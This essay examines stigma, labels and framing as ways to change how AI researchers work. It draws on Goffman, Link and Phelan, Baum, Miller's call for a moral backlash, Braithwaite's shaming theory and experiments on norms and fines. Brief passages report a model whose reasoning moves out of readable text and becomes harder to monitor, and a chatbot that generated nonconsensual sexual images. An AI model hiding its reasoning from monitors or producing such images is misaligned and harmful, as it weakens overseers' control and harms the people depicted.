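# Framing and stigma as ways to change how AI researchers work

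## Framing, labels and stigma in research communities

Some people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) want to stigmatise risky work. They call particular experiments, product releases and jobs irresponsible, hoping that researchers will give them up. The risk scholar Seth Baum has discussed stigma as a way to reduce such work. It requires no law or regulator, but it does require people to repeat the judgement and researchers to care what those people think. Scientists have used stigma on one another before. Joffe, Rossetto and colleagues (2017) recount in *Stigma in science* how geneticists distanced themselves from "eugenics" after the Second World War, and how seismologists later did much the same with "earthquake prediction".

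In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released an AI model called Grok 4. The choice of words matters in describing this event, which can be called both a capability advance and a reckless release without contradiction. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, counted Grok 4 among the new systems with major gains in ability and some dangerous behaviours. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that xAI had published no system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's performance, limits and dangers. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

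Framing means presenting the same facts so that one aspect or value stands out. Calling a new model "a capability advance" draws attention to what it can do, while calling it "a reckless release" draws attention to what the company left undone. A frame doesn't have to condemn anyone. For example, OpenAI's model Astra reportedly uses a technique called recurrent depth, which moves part of the model's reasoning out of readable text and into internal calculations. According to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), the technique lowers cost and improves performance but makes the reasoning harder to monitor. An engineer may truthfully mention only the savings, and a safety researcher may truthfully mention only the lost oversight.

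A label is a short name that puts a practice or a person in a category and judges it. "Reckless" is a label because the word itself expresses disapproval. Marks also appealed to a norm, a shared expectation about what members of a group do (a descriptive norm) or ought to do (an injunctive norm). He said the omission broke with the practice of other major laboratories, and Nolan's account mostly supports him on both kinds of norm. Leading laboratories usually publish system cards with their strongest models, though Google and OpenAI had sometimes released the model first and the card later. Support for the injunctive norm comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which xAI had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and which included promises of transparency about capabilities and risk assessments.

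A sanction is a penalty that others impose for breaking a rule or norm. Sanctions range from mild, like Marks's public rebuke, to severe, like loss of funding. Stigma goes further by attaching a label that lowers people's standing and leads others to shun or disadvantage them. For example, other laboratories might reject an engineer's job application because the engineer had worked on Grok 4, though Nolan reports no such consequence.

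The kind of work matters as well as its label. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, for instance by keeping their reasoning open to inspection. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable general models and usually employ people to do both. Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose but yields results that could also cause serious harm. In OpenAI's tests, for example, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws, which the company said it was reporting to the maintainers. An attacker with the same model could have exploited them.

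### What turns a bad name into a stigma

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman traced the word to signs that the Greeks cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors. He used it for a "deeply discrediting" attribute, one that reduces a person to somebody tainted in the eyes of others. He added that the same attribute can discredit one person and be ordinary in another. For example, he quotes a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library in case an acquaintance saw him, whereas a middle-class boy would walk in without a thought. Similarly, work on a powerful new model may raise an engineer's standing among product teams and lower it among safety researchers.

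Goffman sorted stigmas into bodily deformities, blemishes of character, and the "tribal" stigmas of race, nation and religion. Scientists whose research is called irresponsible are accused of a blemish of character, which people infer from a known record. An academic's record is largely public because it consists of signed papers, so Goffman would call an academic accused in this way "discredited". An engineer on a confidential project is at most "discreditable", because outsiders don't know who did what and the engineer can keep quiet about it.

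Goffman made two other observations that bear on whether condemnation can change conduct. He considered it pivotal that stigmatised people usually share the standards of those who look down on them, and can therefore feel shame. But he acknowledged that some people are protected by their own beliefs and think their critics are at fault. He also noted that people often support a norm that they do not think applies to them, as a businessman may expect monks to be ascetic. Similarly, a capabilities researcher could approve of strict caution in virology but see no bearing on machine learning.

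Goffman's definition leaves open how much has to happen before a bad name becomes a stigma. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, defined stigma more strictly as labelling, stereotyping, separation, status loss and discrimination occurring together where the labellers hold power. Suppose a computer scientist publishes a model that finds flaws in software, and colleagues call the publication irresponsible.

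Colleagues who label a researcher pick one feature out of a whole career and name it. Link and Phelan prefer the word "label" to "attribute" or "mark" because a label is something people attach to someone, and it may or may not be accurate. Women were once labeled witches, for example. Stereotyping begins when listeners associate the label with further traits, such as vanity or indifference to other people's lives. In an experiment they describe, Link and colleagues gave readers a description of a person identified as either a former mental patient or a former back-pain patient. Readers who believed mental patients were dangerous rejected the former mental patient, but that belief did not affect how they treated the former back-pain patient. A label's effect therefore depends on what the audience already believes. The public already has a stereotype of scientists. In *Why Frankenstein is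 a Stigma Among Scientists*, Nagy, Wylie and colleagues (2017) argue that Mary Shelley's story has become a stigma on the profession.

Separation shows in grammar. People say that someone has cancer but that someone is a schizophrenic, which defines the person by the illness. The computer scientist is separated in the same way when people go from saying "she published something irresponsible" to "she is one of the irresponsible ones". Status loss and discrimination follow if she then receives fewer invitations, weaker references or no grant. Link and Phelan stress that these later losses can occur without anyone intending them. Once her status has dropped, people may pass her over simply because it is low, without knowing why it dropped.

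The last condition for stigma is power. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call some of the staff "pill pushers", think them cold and arrogant, avoid them and joke about them. The patients have gone through every other step, but the staff do not become a stigmatised group, because the patients lack the power to give their judgement consequences. By this definition, a critical post about an AI company is only a label, perhaps with a stereotype attached, until somebody with control over jobs, money or esteem acts on it.

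### Criticism of a method

Scientists routinely criticize each other's methods without stigmatizing anyone. The difference between criticism and stigma is easiest to see in seismology, where both occur. In 2012, Joffe and colleagues interviewed 17 earthquake scientists, nearly all based in Britain. Most said that nobody can predict the time, place and size of an earthquake with present tools, or that the physical system is too chaotic to allow it. These are claims about the world that a successful method would refute. Other remarks concerned reputation. One scientist said that people would think anyone who announced a forthcoming earthquake "a bit of a nut". Another said that an interest in earthquake prediction is the last thing you want on your CV, because it looks bad.

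An objection to a method should be dropped once the author fixes the fault, but stigma tends to remain. Goffman observed that others often see a person who has corrected a blemish as someone with a record of having corrected one.

Admittedly, calling a release irresponsible is not an objection to a method either. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) separates methodological rigor, which concerns whether a method is appropriate and correctly applied, from normative rigor, which concerns what norms and values shape the work and whether they are appropriate. Marks's complaint was mainly normative, but it concerned an act and gave a reason, and xAI could have answered it by publishing the report. Moral criticism is therefore possible without stigma, although listeners easily apply a word like "reckless" to the people as well as the act.

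### Why scientists are exposed, and company staff less so

Academic researchers depend on the good opinion of people who do similar work. Colleagues review their papers and grant applications, sit on hiring committees and decide whether to co-author papers with them. Only one of the 17 seismologists worked on earthquake prediction, and that person blamed hostile reviewers for stalling their research and career. This is one person's account, and the reviewers may have had good scientific reasons. Still, Joffe and colleagues describe a plausible loop in which a topic with a bad reputation attracts less money, which leads to weaker work, which confirms the reputation. Researchers who expect a penalty may also drop or reword a project before anyone has objected.

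The same dependence can hurt those who raise concerns. In *Abstracted Away* (Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa, 2026), three graduate students who study the harms of AI describe how colleagues' reactions made them doubt that they belonged in the field. They analysed only their own experience, so their account illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is. Still, it suggests that the people whom critics would like to shame may be the ones with the power to stigmatise.

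Employees of a rich company are less exposed to stigma. Their employer pays for salaries and computers itself, so their work does not depend on a panel of outside reviewers. They can publish little and still have a career. They also spend their days among people who do the same work, and Goffman noted that stigmatised people draw much moral support from others who share their stigma. An outside critic who calls them reckless has about as little power to harm them as patients who call the staff treating them "pill pushers". When Nolan asked xAI whether a system card for Grok 4 existed, the company did not reply. An adviser to xAI said publicly that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

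Well-paid employees can still doubt their own work. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who warned that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (IBTimes UK) says some insiders argued that new training should stop. Such employees already share much of the critics' standard, and Goffman thought that sharing a standard made shame possible. They may not act on that standard, though, because their employer controls their jobs. CNN (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive after she opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The timing does not establish that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting, but colleagues may conclude that speaking up would put their own jobs at risk.

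### Who applies the label, and to what

Labels can be applied to acts, projects, fields or people, and evidence about one kind of label does not automatically apply to another. Marks condemned an act, releasing a model without a report, and anyone can check whether the next release includes one. CNN described a global backlash against a project, xAI's Grok chatbot, which for weeks had generated pornographic images of women and children without their consent, until the company stepped in. A project can be closed or repaired, but it can also continue under another name. In a stigmatised field such as earthquake prediction, change appears slowly in publications, grants and doctoral students' choices, and it is hard to tell whether stigma caused it or the research simply failed. For labels applied to people, most of the evidence comes from careers and interviews, and those who left the profession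 are the hardest to find.

Who applies the label matters as much. Peers understand the work and control reviews and references, so their disapproval can affect a scientist directly. But peers may also be competitors, and a company can dismiss their criticism as commercial whether or not it is. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*, quotes a critic of xAI who had hesitated to post because they worked for a rival, and who insisted that the criticism was "not about competition". The public has little say over who gets a grant, but it can stop buying a product, and its anger gives politicians a reason to act.

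Politicians can back a label with legal penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If researchers left that work after such a law, their leaving would not show that stigma had worked, because the threat of prison would be enough to explain it. The same problem arises, less severely, whenever condemnation comes with a funding rule or a ban.

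### What would count as success

A label succeeds if researchers do less of the risky practice than they otherwise would. Vocabulary is much easier to change than practice, so one has to look at the work itself to know which has changed. The American Eugenics Society renamed itself the Society for the Study of Social Biology. Goffman considered finding a softer word a routine task for representatives of stigmatised groups. Seismologists say "forecasting" where an earlier generation said "prediction", but in their case the activity is different too. A forecast gives the probability of an earthquake over decades, whereas a prediction gives a specific date and time.

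Promises are also a poor measure. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported a Future of Life Institute finding that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. A company that makes a pledge under criticism may drop it when the criticism dies down. A system card for Grok 4 would have satisfied the norm that Marks invoked, but it would have reduced the danger only if xAI had tested the model properly and been prepared to delay or change it in response to bad results.

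The practice must also decline overall, not just move to a less scrupulous laboratory or out of public view. If frontier companies responded to accusations of recklessness by releasing fewer models and using their strongest ones only in-house, there would be fewer releases to condemn, but the development of dangerous systems would continue. An Anthropic spokesperson said in the exchange reported by IBTimes UK that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

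## The argument over stigmatising work on advanced AI

People who agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic disagree about whether to stigmatise those who build it. Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) supplied useful terms for that disagreement before it became heated. Baum divided the ways of influencing AI researchers into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. An extrinsic measure comes from outside the research community and applies whether or not researchers agree with it. It may be a constraint, such as a law forbidding certain designs, or an incentive, such as a grant for safer ones. An intrinsic measure makes researchers want to build safe AI. Baum thought that earlier writers had concentrated on extrinsic measures and paid too little attention to the psychology of the researchers they hoped to influence.

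Baum argued that people's reactions to outside pressure can decide whether a measure works. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. By contrast, he noted that some people believe a constitutional ban on flag burning might lead more people to burn flags in protest against censorship. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) relayed his warning that AI regulations may lead researchers to look for ways around them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Baum took his examples from other fields because little research of this kind existed on AI. His warning is a reasonable hypothesis about AI researchers, but he had not tested it on them.

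Baum counted stigma among the intrinsic measures, along with social norms, respected messengers and appealing ways of framing safe AI. His non-technical summary has one sentence on stigma, which suggests that it could attach to AI that is not beneficial, without mentioning the people who build it. His other proposals treat those people gently. According to Everitt, Lea and Hutter, he suggested describing AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assuring them that a focus on safety does not threaten their jobs. He also suggested getting researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, then reminding them when they fall short. The discomfort of contradicting oneself, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, may then bring a researcher's beliefs into line with the public statement, but only if the researcher is still willing to talk to the critic.

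Shunning is hard to count as an intrinsic measure. Baum said in a note that social sanctions are extrinsic because they use a social penalty as an incentive, although they can also foster norms. The difference between intrinsic and extrinsic measures matters most when nobody is watching. An engineer who has come to feel ashamed of releasing untested models will avoid it even in secret, while one who only fears losing friends has a reason to hide the work.

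The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) raised a similar worry in a report on publication norms. It suggested that if journals and conferences refused risky papers, they might create a "black market" for research that mainstream critics never see. The institute still thought this danger too small to justify leaving the norms unchanged, because researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. That reason applies more to academics than to company engineers, who can do without publications.

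### Miller's forecast of a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, expects much more from stigma than Baum did. He made his case in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), an entry in a contest on how likely AGI was by 2043. The pace of AI development, he wrote, depends on how hard the technical problems are and on how much talent, money and hardware go into solving them. He thought forecasters concentrated on the technical problems and assumed the resources would keep growing, even though an angry public could cut them off.

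Miller believed that most of the anger already existed. Generations have grown up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, so campaigners need only connect an old fear with a current event. He expected AI to cause many such events, including mass unemployment among white-collar professionals, pornography that imitates real people, and killings with hacked cars or drones. Unemployed lawyers and accountants would have the time and education to organise a movement. He also claimed that moral disgust spreads by contact, so people who regard an activity as evil also avoid those who pay for it or do business with it.

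Miller expected AI companies to then start losing researchers, investors and suppliers. He thought researchers were especially vulnerable because they are used to prestige and have little experience of being hated. They could also earn a good living in gaming or cybersecurity, so he expected most of them to change fields once AI work made them unwelcome as friends, tenants and spouses. Investors would sell their shares in any corporation with a stigmatised AI division, and the falling price would push the corporation to get rid of it. Suppliers of chips, cloud computing, legal advice and even catering would refuse to work with AI companies. Legislators would find bans easier to pass, and citizens would report violations because they already thought the conduct was wrong. Miller cited chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s as precedents, saying that public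 revulsion had prepared the way for prohibition.

Several readers accepted that a backlash could happen but doubted it would be strong enough. One argued that the stigma would have to be about as universal as the stigma on incest, since developers of cryptocurrency and gene editing had carried on in large communities that ignored the outrage. A reader of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* said that Miller's reasoning about sex would have predicted bans on the internet and video games. This reader also complained that Miller had left out the huge rewards of AGI, and compared AGI to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it grows too large. Another forum user, who asked *Are there other technologies besides AGI whose development has been slowed* by stigma, suggested nuclear power and gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or other organisms new abilities,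 but pointed out that nuclear bombs and power stations still exist and that few people stigmatise nuclear scientists.

The objection about rewards is the hardest for Miller to answer. Neither mustard gas nor human cloning had a commercial market nearly as large as AI's. Miller has also cited behaviour genetics as a field that stigma held back, and a critic replied that it is a niche subject with little money behind it. In 2025 Miller put the AI industry's spending on research at around $200 billion a year. That spending shows that the first two years of public alarm had not cut off funding, though it doesn't refute a forecast that runs to 2043.

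### The plea of 2025

In the 2023 essay, Miller said he was taking no position on whether a backlash would be good, but by 2025 he was calling for one. He did so in a forum reply to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Soares urged people to state their real beliefs about the danger without embarrassment, because he thought a speaker who seems ashamed of a belief teaches listeners to treat it as shameful. Miller replied that courage about technical judgements was not enough, and that critics should also have the courage to condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and defend the AI industry.

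Miller argued that people pass moral judgement on other people, and seldom on abstractions such as competitive pressure. Parents who saw someone threaten their child would denounce that person. He therefore thought that critics who say an industry may kill everybody's children, yet stay friendly with its staff, sound as if they don't mean it. He added that critics had tried friendliness for a decade, keeping up a dialogue with the companies, and some had joined them, but capabilities still advanced faster than safety. Ostracism, by contrast, has in his view enforced cooperation among social primates for millions of years. He concluded that critics should call people in the industry evil and shun them, and later offer them redemption if they blow the whistle on their employers and join the opposition.

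Some steps in Miller's argument are weaker than others. The claim about credibility is plausible for a general audience, but Miller didn't test it, and a tone that convinces parents may repel engineers. It is also hard to show that dialogue has failed, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. As for the evolutionary argument, ostracism was a terrible threat in small groups whose members could not survive alone, but an engineer rejected by one group of friends can find another at work.

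One participant in the discussion made much the same point, saying that moral stigma works only on a captive audience. He gave the example of nuclear weapons, whose developers carried on despite moral condemnation. The physicist Edward Teller did lose the friendship of many colleagues, but by this account it was because he testified against Robert Oppenheimer at the hearing that led to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance, not because he was enthusiastic about bigger bombs. If so, physicists were capable of ostracising a colleague, but did so only for an offence against another physicist.

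Miller answered with a list of movements that had used stigma, including the campaigns against slavery, vivisection and landmines. The list moved his critic from rejection to uncertainty, but the critic still thought calling people evil succeeds only late in a campaign, once most of the public agrees. He suggested that disapproval may well deter meat-eaters in parts of India where most people are vegetarian. But where vegetarians are rare, calling meat-eaters murderers forces onlookers to decide which side is bad, and they may decide against the vegetarians. Researchers have run experiments on this risk, which they call a negative radical flank effect.

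It is unclear whether critics of AI are a small minority. The same critic cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. Miller concluded that most people already agreed with his side without knowing they were a majority, and that what remained was to make the agreement public. He may be right, but agreeing with a survey statement about priorities is a much smaller step than refusing to rent a flat to an engineer. Another participant gave Miller better support by pointing out a difference between AI and meat. Almost everyone who eats meat takes part in factory farming, so calling it cruel accuses most of the audience, whereas most people do not build AI and can condemn those who do without condemning themselves.

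As Miller's critic also noticed, campaigns against weapons, fossil fuels and tobacco mostly targeted companies, executives and politicians, and rarely attacked researchers personally. These historical comparisons therefore provide little evidence about how such personal attacks affect a research field.

### Condemning the work or the worker

Some participants shared Miller's alarm but wanted him to condemn something else. One proposed that critics could tell a researcher that the work is evil, or that the company's goal is among the worst imaginable, but should not tell most researchers that they are evil people. He argued that people usually leave a set of beliefs, and the friends who share them, gradually, and that attacking their character makes each step harder. Miller accepted that his approach would polarise people, but thought the time to do so was while critics still had some leverage.

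Another participant, who had joined protests outside AI companies, judged their employees' conduct almost as severely as Miller did. He believed most people at the big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in human history and were morally responsible for it, and he thought the United Nations might reasonably prosecute them. Yet he would not call them all evil, because he didn't know enough about their characters and because anyone who wrongly makes that accusation owes the accused a good deal. Miller said this was the same judgement in gentler words.

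Saying that someone is taking part in an atrocity is not quite the same as calling them evil. The first judgement is about one activity and leaves open how the person treats friends or would behave in another job, while to call them evil is to predict bad behaviour everywhere. Link and Phelan described this kind of stereotyping as a step towards stigma, and the critics have little evidence for the prediction in the case of most AI company employees. Another commenter objected sarcastically that others could use the same tactic, and that he had enemies of his own he would like to declare evil.

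The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite built a theory around the difference between condemning an act and condemning a person. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), he argued that people fear the disapproval of those close to them more than they fear official punishment, but that the effect of disapproval depends on how others express it. In reintegrative shaming, family, friends or colleagues condemn what the offender did while still treating the offender as one of them, and they make clear when the matter is over. In stigmatising shaming, they treat the offender as a bad person indefinitely. Braithwaite expected stigma to make reoffending more likely, because an outcast has little respect left to lose and is likely to seek out other outcasts who think the rules are wrong. He later helped to test this prediction on nursing homes.

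xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report shows how the theory might apply to AI. A reintegrative critic would call the omission reckless, keep talking to xAI's engineers, and give them credit if the next model came with a proper report. A stigmatising critic would treat having worked on Grok 4 as a permanent mark against an engineer, whatever the company published later. The engineers would then gain nothing among their critics by doing better, and might as well listen only to colleagues who thought that the fuss was absurd.

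Miller's plea is partly reintegrative, because he wants to offer redemption. But he wants the offer to come after months of shame, despair and ostracism, and he wants the redeemed engineer to return as an opponent of the industry. In Braithwaite's model, by contrast, the people who shame an offender maintain their relationship with the offender throughout.

Two features of AI work make Braithwaite's advice harder to follow. First, his theory works best when the offender and the community broadly agree that the act was wrong, as thieves and their families usually do about theft. Many AI employees think their work is good for the world, so they may take condemnation as a mere difference of opinion. Second, the act being condemned is sometimes the job itself. If a company has failed to publish a report, it can publish it and its staff can keep their jobs. But if the offence is doing capabilities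 research at all, researchers can only put it right by giving up that research, which makes it hard to condemn the work without also condemning the worker.

### A reply from one of the people to be stigmatised

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, joined the discussion as one of the intended targets of the stigma. He worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and said he had chosen the job because he took the risk seriously. He doubted that stigma would work. He compared it to the approach of the animal-rights organisation PETA, which he didn't think had worked very well either, and argued that radicals often delay the causes they support.

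By the time Barak wrote, participants arguing about what makes somebody evil had brought up Adolf Eichmann, one of the organisers of the Holocaust, and one of them had hinted that careerists in AI companies resembled Eichmann. Barak, much of whose extended family was murdered in the Holocaust, found the comparison abhorrent. He said it did not make him want to talk to the people who made it, whether or not they decided to boycott him.

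One participant answered Barak's reply by defending the severity of the condemnation, though not the comparison. He said that if his own beliefs about the risk were even roughly correct, he had to conclude that people at the leading companies were committing the greatest atrocity in history. He thought Barak didn't have to agree but ought to understand how a careful person could reach that conclusion. He also said he respected those at the companies who acted as though their mistakes could do unprecedented harm. Employees can meet this standard without resigning, which makes it more useful than Miller's for anyone who wants to influence them.

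Barak's testimony has some value because almost everyone else in the argument was guessing how people like him would react. Still, he is one person, and people who resent a criticism may act on it later without saying so. He described something like reactance, the resistance people put up when they feel pressured, but he reported no change in his work in either direction. The visible harm was to the conversation. Barak had been reading the forum to hear other views and had ordered Soares's forthcoming book, so critics already had an attentive listener inside OpenAI. Soares thought it fair to ask whether critics who think the work evil lack courage if they won't say so, but he asked participants not to discuss whether AI company employees are evil people.

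### Should safety staff be exempt?

Barak's job raises the question of whether people who are worried about AI should work at AI companies, which sharply divides critics of the industry. Such people have often taken these jobs, either to do safety research or to have some influence over decisions. Miller would not exempt them from the stigma. He dismissed much of the safety work at these companies as public relations that makes a dangerous project look responsible. In the discussion of his 2023 essay, he and others also blamed donors who had supported the companies in the hope of steering them. He thought these donors had underestimated the pull of profit and personal ambition.

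An Anthropic employee took the opposite view. He worked on capabilities rather than safety because he thought his work there reduced the risk of catastrophe on balance. He put the chance that this was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at around 25%, and he thought capabilities work at other companies was probably bad for the world. He also thought that working at an AI company showed less of a failure of character than working at a tobacco company, since most AI staff do not believe they are doing harm. Miller called this special pleading and said the tobacco job only seems worse because campaigners have spent decades stigmatising tobacco. Another participant added that sincere ignorance is a poor excuse for people who have put themselves in a position to affect everyone, and that people are sometimes legally liable for harm they did not intend.

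In a 2022 essay on why so few people in AI safety were trying to slow AI progress, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. The comparison makes AI safety look compromised, and Miller likewise complained that critics spare AI developers because they are friends, neighbours and housemates. But Alexander also gave the case for the alliance. He argued that the leading companies of the time took safety more seriously than some of their rivals, and that a campaign that slowed only the companies willing to listen might let the others take the lead.

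Exempting all safety staff from stigma would be easy to abuse, since a company can call almost any team a safety team. But with no exemptions, safety researchers would be the employees most likely to feel ashamed and resign, because they are the most likely to share the critics' standards. Whether critics should want them to resign depends on what the researchers accomplish in their jobs and who would replace them.

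### Who leaves, and who takes their place

Economists call it adverse selection when the terms of a deal attract the wrong people or drive away the right ones. Stigma could do this to a research field. If the most conscientious people mind criticism the most, they will leave first, and the work will pass to people who care less. Miller himself observed in his essay that researchers in long-stigmatised subjects, such as sex differences, had become a self-selected group of disagreeable and thick-skinned people. He was contrasting them with AI researchers, who had not yet toughened up, but his observation also suggests that a long campaign of stigma might leave the same sort of people in AI.

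A hypothetical example illustrates when the objection holds. Suppose a field has 40 careful researchers, who each add 1 unit of risk, and 60 less careful researchers, who each add 2, for a total of 160 units. A stigmatising label then drives out half of the careful researchers and a tenth of the others.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Careful researchers | Less careful researchers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
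| Before the label | 40 | 60 | 160 |
| After people leave | 20 | 54 | 128 |
| After less careful recruits fill all 26 vacancies | 20 | 80 | 180 |

If nobody replaces the 26 people who left, the label reduces total risk by a fifth, even though the average researcher has become slightly more dangerous. If less careful recruits fill every vacancy, the label increases total risk. Total risk stays the same if such recruits fill 16 of the 26 vacancies, or about 62%, and the rest stay empty.

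The threshold is 62% because the 26 people who left carried an average of about 1.23 units of risk each (32 in total), while each replacement carries 2. In general, the break-even share is the average risk of those who leave divided by the risk of each replacement. If the label had driven out careful and less careful people in proportion to their numbers, the threshold would be 80%. If it had driven out only careful people, it would be 50%. The threshold also falls if the company fills its remaining vacancies instead of leaving them empty. If careful recruits take all of those, total risk returns to 160 once less careful people have taken six of the 26 jobs, or 23%.

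These sums assume that every researcher adds risk, which is disputed for safety staff. If each careful person instead removes 1 unit of risk, by catching dangerous faults or persuading managers to delay a release, the field starts with a total of 80 units. After the same departures the total is 88, so the label has done harm even though nobody has filled the vacancies. With these departure rates, the label raises total risk whenever careful people remove more than 0.6 units each on average. Miller could reply that safety staff add risk by making a reckless company look respectable, in which case their departure would reduce risk by even more than the table suggests.

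The sums also leave out any change in behaviour among those who stay, although changing behaviour is the usual purpose of criticism. In the table's worst case, less careful recruits fill every vacancy. If the label also led all 80 less careful researchers to reduce their risk from 2 units to 1.5, the total would be 140, well below its starting level. A reduction to 1.75 would bring the total back to that level. A label that changes how the remaining staff work can therefore reduce total risk even if some careful people leave. That favours criticism of particular practices, which staff can change while keeping their jobs, over criticism of the job itself.

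Finding the real values would require employment records, which could show which researchers left after a campaign, how long their posts stayed empty and who filled them. It would also require knowing where the researchers went, because a careful engineer who moves to a rival leaves the overall risk unchanged, while one who takes up independent safety research may reduce it. Job applications would show whether the label also put off newcomers, and which kinds. Companies hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it. Public resignations, such as those of 2026, are easier to count but cover only the people who chose to explain themselves.

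The risk that each person adds or removes is much harder to measure. One could compare similar teams before and after a careful member left to see whether they skipped tests, ignored warnings or released models sooner. Critics would still need to know whether the person left because of the stigma or for better pay, exhaustion or a quarrel with a manager.

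## Experiments on condemnation, norms and framing

Employment records might one day show how a campaign of stigma changed a field, but an experiment could better isolate the cause. The experimenter would condemn the work of some randomly chosen researchers and leave the rest alone. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI researchers. Psychologists, economists and sociologists have instead tested separate steps on which a label's effect depends, such as whether disapproval changes what people do and how many dissenters it takes to change a group. Their subjects, mostly householders, parents and people answering online questionnaires, had little at stake. The longest of these studies lasted 20 weeks, much less than the decades of a scientific career.

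### Approval and disapproval

Electricity use is a convenient test of disapproval because a meter records what people actually do. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment on 290 households in San Marcos, California. The researchers left messages on each household's door saying how much electricity it had used and how much the average household nearby had used, which is a descriptive norm. For half the households, chosen at random, they added an injunctive norm by drawing a happy face if the household had used less than average and a sad face if it had used more.

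Among heavy users who received only the figures, consumption fell from 21.5 to 20.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, or about 6%. Among light users it rose from 10.4 to 11.3, or about 9%, apparently because they had learned that they could use more and still fit in. The happy face prevented most of this rise. Light users who received one went from 10.3 to 10.6, a change small enough to be due to chance, and their consumption had still hardly changed three weeks later.

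The sad face had less effect. Heavy users who received it cut their consumption by 1.7 kWh a day, compared with 1.2 kWh for heavy users who received only the figures, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that approval keeps people who already behave well from slipping, but very little evidence that disapproval improves other people's behaviour.

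The finding about approval is also uncertain. Schultz and colleagues compared each group with its own earlier readings, without a group that received no message. A household that uses unusually little electricity in one fortnight will often use more in the next, so some of the rise among light users may have been chance. A safer comparison is between light users who received the happy face and those who didn't. The published figures imply a gap of 0.65 kWh a day in the first week, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 0.45, so chance could easily explain it. Over the next three weeks the gap was 0.88, with a standard error of about 0.43, so the gap was only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

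If the result holds for AI companies, critics should be careful about announcing how common bad practice is. A laboratory that tests its models for three months may decide that most of that time is wasted if it learns that its rivals test theirs for two weeks. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that the largest companies had weakened their safety commitments, and this news could have the same effect on any company that has kept its own. Praising that company in the same report might prevent this. The result may not hold, though, because saving electricity also saves money and nearly everyone approves of it, while giving up capabilities research can end an engineer's career and many colleagues would think the sacrifice pointless.

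### Penalties that displace guilt

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) tested a real penalty rather than a sad face, and found that fining parents for picking up their children late made lateness more common. The study followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later, the six centres cancelled the fine.

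| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced a fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended. The study covered only ten centres, but the effect was large, and there was no comparable rise at the four centres without a fine.

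The two economists offered two explanations. One is that the fine removed parents' guilt about coming late. Parents had thought of the teacher as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse, but the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. The service was cheap, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents kept this outlook after the fine ended. The other explanation is that the fine showed parents that the worst penalty for lateness was 10 shekels. The contract had never specified a penalty, so until then they may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child.

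Gneezy and Rustichini said they could not tell from their data which of these explanations was right. They did find a hint of the first in another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. People promised a tenth of a shekel per correct answer did worse than people who were told nothing about payment by results. Merely attaching a price seems to have changed how people saw the task.

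The two explanations have different implications for stigma. If fines displace guilt because people who pay feel they have settled the matter, public criticism usually avoids that danger. But if fines show people how mild the consequences are, criticism can do the same. A company that releases a model without a safety report may expect to lose customers and many of its staff. If it faces only a few days of angry posts, the company and its rivals learn that they can skip the report without serious consequences. Critics would then do better to say nothing than to announce a boycott they cannot organise.

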